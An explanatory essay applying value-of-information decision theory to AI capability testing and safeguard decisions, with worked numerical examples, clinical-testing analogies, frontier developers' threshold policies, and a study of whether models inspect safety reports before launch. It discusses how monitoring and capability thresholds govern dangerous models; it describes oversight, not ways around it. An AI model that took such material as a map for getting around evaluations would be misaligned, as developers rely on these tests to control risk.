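# Why AI capability tests are worth most near a decision threshold, and when they are not

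## Capability tests, safeguard decisions and the value of information

A capability test measures what an AI model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous domain such as breaking into computer systems or working with pathogens. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, run these tests before releasing a model and sometimes during training. Outside evaluators run them too. The results inform the safeguard decision, which is whether to add a set of protections to the model. Good tests are expensive and time for them is short, so someone has to choose which models and dangers to test thoroughly. Decision theory has results on how much it is worth to learn something before acting, and they apply directly to this choice.

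The tests come in several kinds. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, gave an OpenAI model difficult laboratory and research questions and compared its scores with those of PhD-level experts. The model answered about 61% of one set of virology questions correctly, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio also gave the model long tasks to carry out as an agent, counted how often it refused hazardous requests, and had virologists question it by hand. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people perform a task. One group works with the model and another without it, and the uplift is the difference in their performance.

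### From a test result to a safeguard

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning Google DeepMind applies. The developer first describes plausible ways a bad actor could use a model to do severe harm. It uses these to set a capability threshold, the level at which such misuse could occur, and matches that level to a score on a set of test tasks. If the model scores below that score, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to do the harm and needs no special protection. If the model scores above it, the developer adds safeguards: training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting access to vetted users, and securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. In a separate test, developers attack these safeguards to find out whether they are strong enough.

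This pattern is now common. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which included capability thresholds. The thresholds vary considerably in precision. Microsoft defines its thresholds qualitatively because it considers the science of risk assessment still young, while xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

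OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two thresholds in each domain. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a goal.

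On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after early tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, it could not rule out the Critical level. It immediately tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, but continued testing. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks a model to build attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and in both it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections, which included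 monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring during research at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored work uses. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it warned users that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A capability test is worth running because safeguards have these drawbacks. If they had none, a developer would put them on every model and could skip the test.

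Similar models can also get different results. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol together in November 2026, it rated both Critical for cybersecurity, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists many of the tests under the threshold each one informs, which makes the link between measurement and decision explicit.

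### Why testing effort is scarce

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports complaints from some testers that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Several teams often share one connection to the model with a usage cap, which they reach before they can run a large evaluation. Materials can also be expensive. A company that wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test told Axios it would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against hostile governments. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes many of these constraints to the voluntary nature of access, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers.

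SecureBio had little time to assess GPT-6.2 Astra. It got access on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before the public release on November 17. The assessment still led to a change in the model. With one layer of protection switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

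Computing power is another limit. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Optimal stopping* (2026) that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and that evaluators who cap the number of tokens risk underestimating what a model can do. The institute has released a tool that keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This is a sensible way to save computing power, but even a very uncertain score may leave no doubt about what to do, if every plausible value calls for the same action.

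Uplift trials are slower than any of this. The organizers have to recruit participants, assign them to groups and wait while they work, and a laboratory task can take weeks however fast the model is. Expert time is also scarce, because few people can judge whether a model's advice on virology is any good, and a specialist who spends a week on one model can't spend that week on another.

More access would ease the shortage, and some is coming. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, because until recently they often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though doubts remain about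 the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Even with more access and time, evaluators would still have to choose what to test next.

### What a result is worth

The probability a tester gives to the model being dangerous before testing is the prior, and the revised probability after seeing a result is the posterior. A tester who updates correctly does so by conditioning, which means that the new probability of a claim equals the probability the tester previously gave it assuming that result.

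The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a result before deciding, leaving out the cost of the test. To calculate it, take each possible result, find the action that would then look best, and note its expected value. Average these figures, weighting each by the prior probability of its result. Then subtract the expected value of the action that looks best without any test:

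value of information = Σ P(result) × (expected value of the best action given that result) − (expected value of the best action now)

A small example from Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, illustrates the definition. The weather is sunny, windy or rainy, and you think each equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 units whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy, which averages 7, so you would stay in. Now suppose you could first learn whether it is raining. If it is (probability 1/3), you stay in for 8. If it is not (probability 2/3), going out is worth (14 + 6)/2 = 10 on average, so you go. The expected value with the information is (1/3 × 8) + (2/3 × 10), or about 9.33, compared with 8 without it, so the information is worth about 1.33 units. If you could learn the exact weather, you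 would go out only in sunshine, for an average of (14 + 8 + 8)/3 = 10, a gain of 2 units. This gain is the value of perfect information, meaning a test that is never wrong, and no real test on the same question can be worth more.

Capability tests are imperfect in two ways. A test flags only a share of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears only a share of harmless ones (its specificity).

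It is a basic theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the person who gets it updates correctly and can ignore it. Whatever the result, the original choice is still available, and the tester will leave it only for something that now looks better. The theorem also implies that information is worth nothing if no possible result would change the action. If staying indoors were worth 11, for example, you would stay in whether or not you learned that it was raining, so even an accurate report would gain you nothing.

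Philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 paper "On the Principle of Total Evidence" for the theorem, though Pettigrew points out that Janina Hosiasson published a proof in 1931. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard, in "Information Value Theory" (1966), turned the same idea into a practical method for estimating the value of evidence before collecting it.

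The theorem concerns expectations, so a true result can still mislead. In Pettigrew's case, if the day is windy, learning that it is not raining leads you to go out and get 6 units, when you would otherwise have stayed in and got 8. The theorem also assumes that you are free to ignore the result. A developer that has promised to act on every score above a threshold cannot set aside a score it has good reason to distrust, so a poor enough test may leave it worse off, in expectation, than no test. The theorem belongs to standard expected utility theory and fails for some rivals, including Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which values an act by how things are likely to turn out given that one performs it. Safeguard decisions seldom raise the puzzles that divide these theories, so the standard theory is adequate for them.

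### Two meanings of "threshold"

People who discuss AI testing use the word "threshold" for two different things. One is a capability threshold, a level of ability that a company or legislature has written down. The other, called the indifference point here, is the prior probability of danger at which adding safeguards and going without them have equal expected cost. It depends on what the safeguards cost and how bad the harm would be. If monitoring becomes cheaper, the indifference point falls because a smaller chance of danger is enough to justify monitoring, but the wording of the policy doesn't change.

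A tester can be very uncertain whether a model has a dangerous capability and still be sure what to do. Suppose a danger is so severe that a 5% chance of it justifies safeguards, and the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold. The tester should add the safeguards, and only a result strong enough to lower that probability to below 5% would change the decision. In August, OpenAI similarly tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, well before it believed the model had done so.

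The claim to examine is that a capability test is worth most when the tester, before testing, is nearly indifferent between adding safeguards and going without them, and worth little when the tester's prior is far from that point of indifference in either direction. A version of this claim is provable for yes-or-no decisions. If it holds generally, evaluators should spend their limited time on the close calls rather than on models that are almost certainly harmless or almost certainly dangerous.

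Three conditions may weaken the claim that tests are worth most near a decision threshold. First, the threshold may be unclear. If nobody has settled how much capability is too much, a test can return a precise number and still leave the developer unsure whether to act. Second, the prior may be miscalibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often things turn out to be true. A tester who wrongly feels sure that a model is harmless will skip the test that would have exposed the mistake, and the calculation will support that choice because it takes the prior as given. Third, the harms may be heavy-tailed, with extreme outcomes common enough to dominate the average. A test with a slight chance of catching an extreme case can then be worth more than one that resolves a close decision about a modest harm.

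## A yes-or-no safeguard decision worked in numbers

In the simplest safeguard decision, a model is either dangerous or harmless, and the developer either adds safeguards or doesn't. A short proof shows that, in this case, a test is worth most when the developer is close to indifferent between the two choices. Real capabilities and safeguards come in degrees, but the simple case shows why the result holds and how quickly a test loses value as the prior probability that the model is dangerous moves away from the indifference point.

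### A test that is never wrong

Let p be the tester's prior probability that the model is dangerous. The developer can err by leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, which causes a loss of M, or by adding safeguards to a harmless model, which causes a loss of F. This example uses M = 100 and F = 5, measured in dollars or any other shared unit.

Each figure measures how much worse the outcome is than under the best choice for that model. Safeguards have a downside on a dangerous model too, but they are the best choice there, so M is only the extra loss from leaving them off. If a dangerous model would do 105 units of harm, and safeguards with a downside of 5 units would prevent all of it, M is 100. If they would prevent only half of the harm, M is 47.5. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter on medical testing, sets up a doctor's choice to treat or not in the same way,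 and notes that this kind of cost is more strictly called regret.

Without a test, the expected costs of the two choices are:

going without safeguards: p × M = 100p

adding safeguards: (1 − p) × F = 5(1 − p)

They are equal at the indifference point, p = F/(F + M) = 5/105, or about 4.8%. The developer should add safeguards if p is higher than this and go without them if it is lower.

A perfect test removes both mistakes. It is therefore worth exactly what the better of the two untested choices would have cost:

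value of perfect information = the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F

At a prior of 0.1%, a developer without the test would skip safeguards and expect to lose 0.1, so the test is worth 0.1. At 1% it is worth 1.0. At the indifference point it is worth 100 × 5/105, or 4.76. At 50%, a developer without the test would add safeguards, with an even chance of wasting 5, so the test is worth 2.5.

The formula shows why a test's value peaks at the indifference point, where the rising line meets the falling one. Below that point, the developer would go without safeguards, so a test helps by catching dangerous models. Its value rises with p because there are more of them to catch. Above the point, the developer would add safeguards anyway, so a test helps only by sparing harmless models. Its value falls as p rises because fewer models are harmless.

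### What high stakes do to the peak

The peak is at a low probability because M, the loss from a missed danger, is twenty times F. A developer should therefore want safeguards once the odds of danger reach one to twenty, a probability of just under 5%. A tester who puts the probability there thinks danger is unlikely but still can't decide whether to add safeguards.

The value of perfect information rises much faster below the peak than it falls above it. It rises by one unit per percentage point of probability on the lower side and falls by a twentieth of a unit per point on the upper side. It is at half its maximum at about 2.4% and again at about 52%. Distance from the indifference point therefore matters much more on the lower side. A tester at 0.5% is only about four percentage points from that point and would gain very little from a perfect test, while a tester at 30% is about twenty-five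 points away and would still gain 3.5 units.

Greater possible harm makes a test more valuable only up to a limit. Raising M from 100 to 1,000 lowers the indifference point to about 0.5% but raises the peak value only from 4.76 to 4.98. The value can never exceed F, because a developer who adds safeguards without testing loses 5 at most. Greater harm makes safeguards the sensible default over a wider range of priors, where a test can help only by showing that they are unnecessary. More burdensome safeguards have a larger effect on the test's peak value. With M at 100 and F at 20, the indifference point is 16.7%, and a perfect test is worth 16.7 there. F includes the burden of heavy monitoring, delayed releases and blocked legitimate work, so a developer that finds less burdensome protections also lowers the value of its own tests.

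### A test that makes mistakes

Now suppose the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, so that it misses one dangerous model in ten and flags one harmless model in five. A developer who acts on the result has an expected cost of

p × 10% × 100 + (1 − p) × 20% × 5 = 1 + 9p

The test's value is how much it reduces expected loss compared with the better choice made without it. Below the indifference point, this value is 100p − (1 + 9p), or 91p − 1. Above the indifference point, the value is 5(1 − p) − (1 + 9p), or 4 − 14p. Where the expression that applies is negative, the developer does better to ignore the result, so the test is worth nothing.

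The value still rises up to the indifference point and falls after it, but the peak is now 3.33, which is 70% of the value of perfect information at the same prior. At the indifference point, any yes-or-no test in this model is worth a fraction of perfect information equal to the test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, here 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7.

| Prior | Better choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the 90%/80% test |
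|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No safeguards | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1% | No safeguards | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2% | No safeguards | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| 4.76% | Either | 4.76 | 3.33 |
| 10% | Safeguards | 4.50 | 2.60 |
| 20% | Safeguards | 4.00 | 1.20 |
| 50% | Safeguards | 2.50 | 0 |
| 90% | Safeguards | 0.50 | 0 |

Unlike the perfect test, this one has value only at probabilities between 1/91 (1.1%) and 4/14 (28.6%). Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived these two limits for doctors choosing between withholding treatment, testing, and treating at once. They called the lower limit the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold. A doctor should withhold treatment below the first, test between the two, and treat without testing above the second.

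Bayes' rule gives the same limits and shows why they exist. It multiplies the prior odds of danger by a likelihood ratio, the chance of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its chance if the model is harmless. A flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a clear result multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The indifference point corresponds to odds of 0.05. Dividing that by 4.5 gives the lower limit, prior odds of 0.011 or a probability of 1.1%, and dividing it by 0.125 gives the upper limit, odds of 0.4 or a probability of 28.6%. A tester who starts at 1% and sees a flag ends at 4.3%, still too low to justify safeguards. Starting at 30%, a clear result lowers the probability to 5.1%, still too high to leave them off. From the indifference point, a flag raises the probability to 18.4% and a clear result lowers it to 0.6%, so the result determines whether to use safeguards.

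The test is worth nothing when the probability before testing is 50%, where uncertainty about the facts is greatest. A clear result would lower the probability to 11%, which is still more than twice the level that justifies safeguards, so they would be justified whatever the result. With specificity fixed at 80%, the test would need a sensitivity above 96% before a clear result could change the decision.

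Reducing misses mainly raises the upper limit of the range, while reducing false alarms mainly lowers the lower limit. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% moves the upper limit from 28.6% to 80%, but the lower limit only from 1.1% to 1.0%. Raising the specificity from 80% to 95% instead moves the lower limit from 1.1% to 0.3%, but the upper limit only from 28.6% to 32%. A tester who suspects that a model is dangerous, and wants evidence good enough to release it without safeguards, should therefore reduce misses through better prompting, more attempts per task, and more expert effort to draw out what the model can do. A tester who thinks danger is very unlikely has more to gain from reducing false alarms.

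### When the test has a price

Tests also have costs of their own. With a price of T, and writing "se" for sensitivity and "sp" for specificity, the limits become:

lower limit = [(1 − sp)F + T] / [se × M + (1 − sp)F]

upper limit = [sp × F − T] / [(1 − se)M + sp × F]

If the test costs 1 unit, the endpoints are 2/91 and 3/14, so the range of priors that justify testing shrinks to between 2.2% and 21.4%, and the net gain peaks at 2.33 units. At a cost of 3.33 units, the range shrinks to the indifference point, and above that cost no prior would justify the test.

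To find out which problem limits a test's value, UCSF suggests asking whether the test would be worth doing if it were perfect and whether it would be worth doing if it were free. In the safeguard example, a perfect test with a price of 1 would be worth doing at priors between 1% and 80%. At 0.5%, even a perfect test wouldn't be worth its price, so the tester should look for a cheaper one. At 50%, a perfect test would be worth its price, but this one would be worthless even if it were free, so lowering its price wouldn't help.

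The chapter applies the same formulas to a rapid flu test, where the stakes are less lopsided. Treating someone who doesn't have flu wastes $60 of medicine, and failing to treat someone who has it forgoes a net benefit of $100, so treating and not treating are equally good when the probability of flu is 37.5%. A free test with 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity can change the decision if the prior probability of flu is between 4% and 70%. If the test costs $10, that range narrows to 17%–57%. The range would be nearer zero for a disease much more harmful than its treatment, as it is in the safeguard example.

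Tuberculosis is such a disease, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies that estimated the probability at which doctors should start treatment. One of these, from South Africa, asked clinicians what they would do for hypothetical patients with HIV. For an unstable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the answers implied an indifference point of 3.4%, with testing limits of 0.08% and 23% for a common genetic test. The upper limit is close to the one in the safeguard example, but the lower limit is much lower because the genetic test gives far fewer false alarms. For a stable hospital patient, the indifference point was 79.6%, with limits of 8.2% and 97%. The range in which a test is useful can therefore move most of the way across the probability scale even when the disease and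 the test stay the same.

The review also found that thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment were around 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues offer is that doctors feel worse about a death caused by their own unnecessary treatment than about a death from a disease they left untreated. This gap affects which cases are worth testing. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, an indifference point of 3% gives a testing range of 0.7% to 20%, while one of 30% gives 9% to 77%. Two people with these indifference points would send mostly different cases for testing, even if they agreed completely about the evidence.

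### Scores reduced to pass or fail

All these limits assume that the test returns one of two answers, but most capability tests return a score that someone compares with a cutoff. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan (2026) argues that the usual calculation is biased against such tests. The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which fixes the cutoff, but the best cutoff for a graded result depends on the prior. This makes the lower limit too high, the upper limit too low, or both, so doctors who rely on these limits will test too seldom.

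A small extension of the safeguard example shows the effect. Suppose the test really gives one of four scores, with these frequencies:

| Score | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1% | 40% |
| Low | 9% | 40% |
| Middle | 30% | 18% |
| High | 60% | 2% |

If the tester flags every model that scores "middle" or "high", the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity 80%, as before, and the test can again change the decision for priors from 1.1% to 28.6%. But a tester with a prior of 0.5% can flag only "high" scores instead. This cutoff has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, and a "high" score raises the 0.5% prior to about 13%, well above the indifference point. A tester with a prior of 50% can clear only "very low" scores, which lower the probability to 2.4%. If testers can choose the cutoff, the test can change the decision for priors from about 0.2% to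 67%.

The gain at the edges is real but small. At a prior of 50% the test is now worth 0.5 where the fixed calculation gave zero, and at 0.5% it is worth 0.2. If the test costs 1 unit, the corrected range is 1.8% to 33%, compared with 2.2% to 21.4%. The peak also stays where it was. Mungan's point is therefore a correction to how wide the range is, and it weighs most heavily on the decision not to test at all. It applies to any developer that fixes a cutoff in advance and then asks whether a test could matter. (Here the score is graded but the danger is still all or nothing. Graded capability needs a different calculation.)

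### How general the result is

The same test can be worth nearly ten times as much to one person as to another when they differ only in their priors. In an example from Vaccari (2024), *Belief patterns with information processing*, two people each guess which of two states is true, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Both mistakes are equally bad, so the indifference point is 50%. One person starts with a probability of 70% for the first state and the other with 30%. Both see a free signal that is right 60% of the time. It favors the first state, which moves them to 78% and 39%. They can then buy a second signal that is right 80% of the time. The first person expects to guess correctly 78% of the time without it and 80% with it, so it is worth about 0.02. The second expects to go from 61% to 80%, a gain of 0.19. At a price of 0.1, only the second person would buy it.

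Suppose the second signal favors the second state. The person who bought it drops to 14%, while the other, who never sees it, stays at 78%. Both have behaved rationally and the same evidence was available to both, yet they now disagree more than when they started. If the free signal had favored the second state, their roles would have been reversed, with the first person willing to pay 0.19 and the second person 0.02. The rule for choosing tests can therefore leave a miscalibrated prior uncorrected.

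Delquié (2008), in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, proved a much more general version of the result. The value of an information source, measured in utility, is greatest when the decision-maker starts out indifferent between the alternatives, and falls the more strongly they prefer one. This holds under broad conditions, whatever the person's utility function, wealth or other risks. The most that someone would pay for the information follows the same pattern if utility is linear in money, and with a further restriction if it is exponential, but for other utility functions it may do so only approximately. The two measures agree in the safeguard example because the costs are simply added together, but a small company that one bad outcome would bankrupt could not assume that they do.

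Delquié's version also explains why the value of a test tends to rise and then fall as the features of a decision change. In the safeguard example, with the prior fixed at 1%, the 90%/80% test is worth nothing when the harm M is below 110, because even a flag would not justify safeguards. Its value rises to a peak of 3.5 when M is 495, where a developer without the test would be indifferent between using safeguards and not using them. The value then falls back to zero when M is 3,960, because at that point the developer should keep the safeguards even after a clear result. A developer that raises its estimate of the harm may therefore have good reason to cancel a planned test.

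Decisions with more than two options can have more than one indifference point. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2022) gives an example with two possible states and four options. The first option gives 3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The second gives 2 in either state. The third gives 0 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2, and the fourth gives 0 in both, so nobody would choose it. If p is the probability of state 2, the best expected payoff is the largest of 3(1 − p), 2 and 2.5p. The first two options tie at p = 1/3, and the second and third tie at p = 4/5. (A later passage of the paper puts the ties at 1/2 and 3/4, which does not match its own payoffs.) A developer who can release a model freely, release it with moderate protections or hold it back similarly has two indifference points.

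Suppose a weak test is equally likely to move p up or down by ten percentage points. At the first tie, the downward result takes p to 23.3%, where the first option yields 2.3 on average instead of 2, so the test is worth half of that 0.3 gain, or 0.15. At the second tie, the test is worth 0.125 by the same calculation. At p = 1/2 it is worth nothing, because the second option remains best after either result. The value of a weak test therefore peaks at the two ties and is zero over a range between them.

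With a perfect test, the dead zone disappears. The test is worth 0.83 at the first tie, 0.75 at p = 1/2 and 0.6 at the second tie, p = 4/5. Someone at 1/2, who has a clear favorite, would therefore gain more from the test than someone at 4/5, whose best two options are tied. With three options, a strong test is still worth most at a tie, but its value at other ties may not be especially high.

De Lara and Gossner's theorems, which cover any decision with a finite number of possible states, show that when options are tied, even slight information has value if it bears on those options. The value grows in proportion to how far the result is expected to move the prior. In the safeguard example, a test that moves the prior one percentage point either way is worth nothing at a prior of 10% but 0.53 at the indifference point, where a test that moves it half as far is worth half as much.

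Decisions that can be adjusted smoothly follow another pattern. De Lara and Gossner give the example of someone deciding whether, and for how much, to insure a possession. Below a certain probability of loss, about 33% with their figures, the person does not insure, and weak news is worth nothing. At that probability, the person is indifferent between no insurance and a substantial policy, and the value of news is proportional to its strength. Above it, the person is already insured, and news only changes the amount of cover. Since the old amount was nearly right, the gain is proportional to the square of the news's strength, so news half as strong is worth a quarter as much.

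The most important restriction on the yes-or-no result is that the value of a test peaks sharply because the decision jumps from one action to another. A developer that can set the intensity of its monitoring anywhere on a scale will get some value from a small test at almost any prior, without a sharp peak. Safety policies that attach a fixed package of protections to a capability threshold create such a jump, so the result applies to them more directly than to a company that adjusts its precautions gradually.

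### Whether AI models seek safety evidence

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) used SAFE, a September 2026 benchmark, to test how four AI models choose between checking for safety problems and going ahead. Each model played a professional about to launch an AI system, such as a clinical director with a tool for emergency triage. It could inspect a safety report first or launch without reading it. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch earned nothing. The prompts varied the probability that the report contained a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), how severe such problems usually were, and the number of points deducted for inspection, from 0 to 60.

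If we read the stated probability as the chance q that the launch will fail, the payoffs form another yes-or-no decision. Launching without inspection earns 100(1 − q) − 150q = 100 − 250q on average, and canceling earns 0, so the two are equal at q = 40%. With a perfect inspection, the model launches only when the launch will succeed, which earns 100(1 − q) on average. Inspection is then worth 90 − 75 = 15 points at q = 10%, 60 at 40% and 30 at 70%. A model that maximized only points should inspect most often at 40%.

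The observed rates did not clearly follow this pattern. As the stated probability rose from 10% to 70%, inspection rose from 60% to 74% of runs for GPT-5.5, from 60% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 53% for o3. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected nearly every time. Only o3 showed any sign of a peak, inspecting slightly less often at a stated probability of 70% than at 40%.

Tafveez treats the weak response to probability as a puzzle, because the models explain their choices almost entirely with expected-value reasoning. But the arithmetic predicts roughly this weak response between 10% and 70%, because the value of inspection peaks between them. Inspection is worth 15 points at 10% and 30 points at 70%. With prices of 0, 10, 30 and 60 points, a model maximizing its score would inspect at two of the four prices at 10%, and at two or three at 70%, depending on how it breaks a tie. The test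 of the theory is whether models inspect more often at 40% than at either 10% or 70%, and the evidence on that is thin.

The design can't settle the question in any case. The prompts gave the probability that a report would contain an "actionable" issue, not the probability that the launch would fail. Suppose that half of such issues lead to failure and that a launch with a clean report always succeeds. Finding an issue would still justify canceling, because launching would then lose 25 points on average. But inspection would be worth 2.5, 10 and 17.5 points at the three stated probabilities, so a steady rise would be the correct behavior. If fewer than 40% of issues lead to failure, a model that aims only to maximize expected points should launch whatever the report contains, so inspection is worth nothing. The prompts didn't state this share, so the models had to guess it from the description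 of severity.

That would help explain why severity had a much larger effect. Between the mildest and the most severe descriptions, o3's inspection rate rose from 15% to 89% and Sonnet's from 51% to 98%, with most of the change between "low" and "medium". The expected response to a finding in the benchmark's scoring also changes between those two levels, from partial mitigation to a halt. In the mildest description, past problems had been documentation errors that needed no fix before launch. Opus still inspected in 85% of those cases, although nothing the report was likely to contain would have changed the decision.

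The models' responses to losing points for inspecting are easier to interpret. In a separate experiment on 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected when doing so took no points and created no obligations. When inspecting took 60 points, the inspection rate fell to 18% for o3, 32% for Sonnet and 33% for GPT-5.5, but only to 72% for Opus. Under these payoffs, perfect information about the launch is worth at most 60 points, whatever share of the issues lead to failure. Giving up that many points can't raise the average score unless the model expects to fix the problem and launch anyway. Opus may have given weight to harm that the points left out, which would be reasonable for a triage tool, or it may inspect by default.

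A more precise experiment would state the chance of failure directly, deduct a fixed number of points for inspecting, and vary the chance of failure on both sides of 40%. If inspecting deducts 30 points, for example, a model maximizing its score should inspect when the chance of failure is between 20% and 70%, launch without inspecting when it is lower, and cancel without inspecting when it is higher.

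## A capability score measured with error

Most dangerous capabilities come in degrees. An AI model that can break into a bank's computers is more dangerous than one that can only break into a poorly defended computer, so leaving safeguards off is a worse mistake for the first model. A single probability of danger can't represent this difference. Decision theorists therefore often use a score, and let how bad a mistake is depend on how far the score is from the threshold at which safeguards become worthwhile.

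The AI model has a true score, θ, which the tester doesn't know. The tester's prior for θ is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is the tester's best guess, and the standard deviation measures the tester's uncertainty, with about a two-thirds chance that θ is within s of m. The line, T, is the score at which adding safeguards and going without them lead to the same loss. Going without safeguards is a mistake if θ is above T, and adding them is a mistake if θ is below T. Either mistake adds one unit of loss for each point between θ and T.

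Public health researchers frame some decisions the same way. In an example from *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a policy is worth adopting if it averts more than 500 strokes, so its net benefit is the number of strokes averted minus 500. AI developers seldom have such a clear threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes deriving common thresholds for misuse from expected harm, but reports important uncertainties about the numbers for cyberattacks and a lack of data for biology. The calculations below assume T is known.

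### How fast the value falls

Suppose the prior mean m is below the threshold T, so the developer would not use safeguards without a test. A perfect test changes that decision only if the true score θ is above T, in which case it avoids a loss of θ − T. The value of perfect information is the average loss avoided, counting cases where θ is below T as zero.

To calculate it, measure everything in standard deviations. Let d = (T − m)/s be the distance from the best guess to the line, and let z = (θ − m)/s, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The saving θ − T is then s(z − d), and its average is

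value of perfect information = s × ∫ (z − d) φ(z) dz, taken from d upward

= s × [φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d))]

= s × L(d)

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(d) is the probability that z is less than d. The expression in brackets, L, is the unit normal loss function. If m is above the line, the same formula holds by symmetry, with d as the distance in the other direction. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, credits Robert Schlaifer with deriving this solution and the one for imperfect tests in 1959.

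A real test returns the true score plus an error, which we can take to be normal with mean zero and standard deviation e. The tester's new best guess is a weighted average of the result and the old guess, with a weight of s²/(s² + e²) on the result. Because costs rise in a straight line, the developer only has to compare this new guess with T. Before the test, the tester expects the new guess to vary around m with a standard deviation of

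r = s² / √(s² + e²)

The test is therefore worth r × L(D/r), where D is the distance from m to T in points. This is the perfect-test formula with s replaced by r. The table gives the values for s = 1, first for a perfect test and then for one whose error is as large as the prior's spread (e = 1, so r = 0.71).

| Distance to the line, in standard deviations | Perfect test | Test with error of 1 | Share of perfect value |
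|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.28 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.025 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.0005 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.000002 | 0.4% |

The value of the perfect test falls by four-fifths as the estimated score moves one standard deviation away from the threshold, and by nine-tenths of what remains over the next. It falls because the true score is less likely to be on the other side of the threshold and, when it is, lies less far past it on average. At zero, one and two standard deviations, the chance of being on the other side is 50%, 16% and 2.3%, and the average distance past the threshold is 0.80, 0.53 and 0.37 standard deviations. The fall is this steep because the bell curve has thin tails, and it would be slower with a heavy-tailed prior.

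Measurement error lowers a test's value in two ways. A smaller r reduces the value directly, and it also makes any given distance from the decision threshold count for more. Bickel proves that an imperfect test keeps the largest share of a perfect test's value when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options, and that this share falls quickly as the decision-maker comes to prefer either one.

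Bickel's example is an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company expects the well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so its estimate is half a standard deviation above break-even. Perfect information would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey that has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value would cost $2 million but be worth only about $0.8 million. The survey is therefore not worth buying, even though perfect information would be worth nearly twice its price. A correlation of 0.5 gives the survey about a fifth of the value of perfect information, not half. To be worth $2 million, the survey would need a correlation above 0.7.

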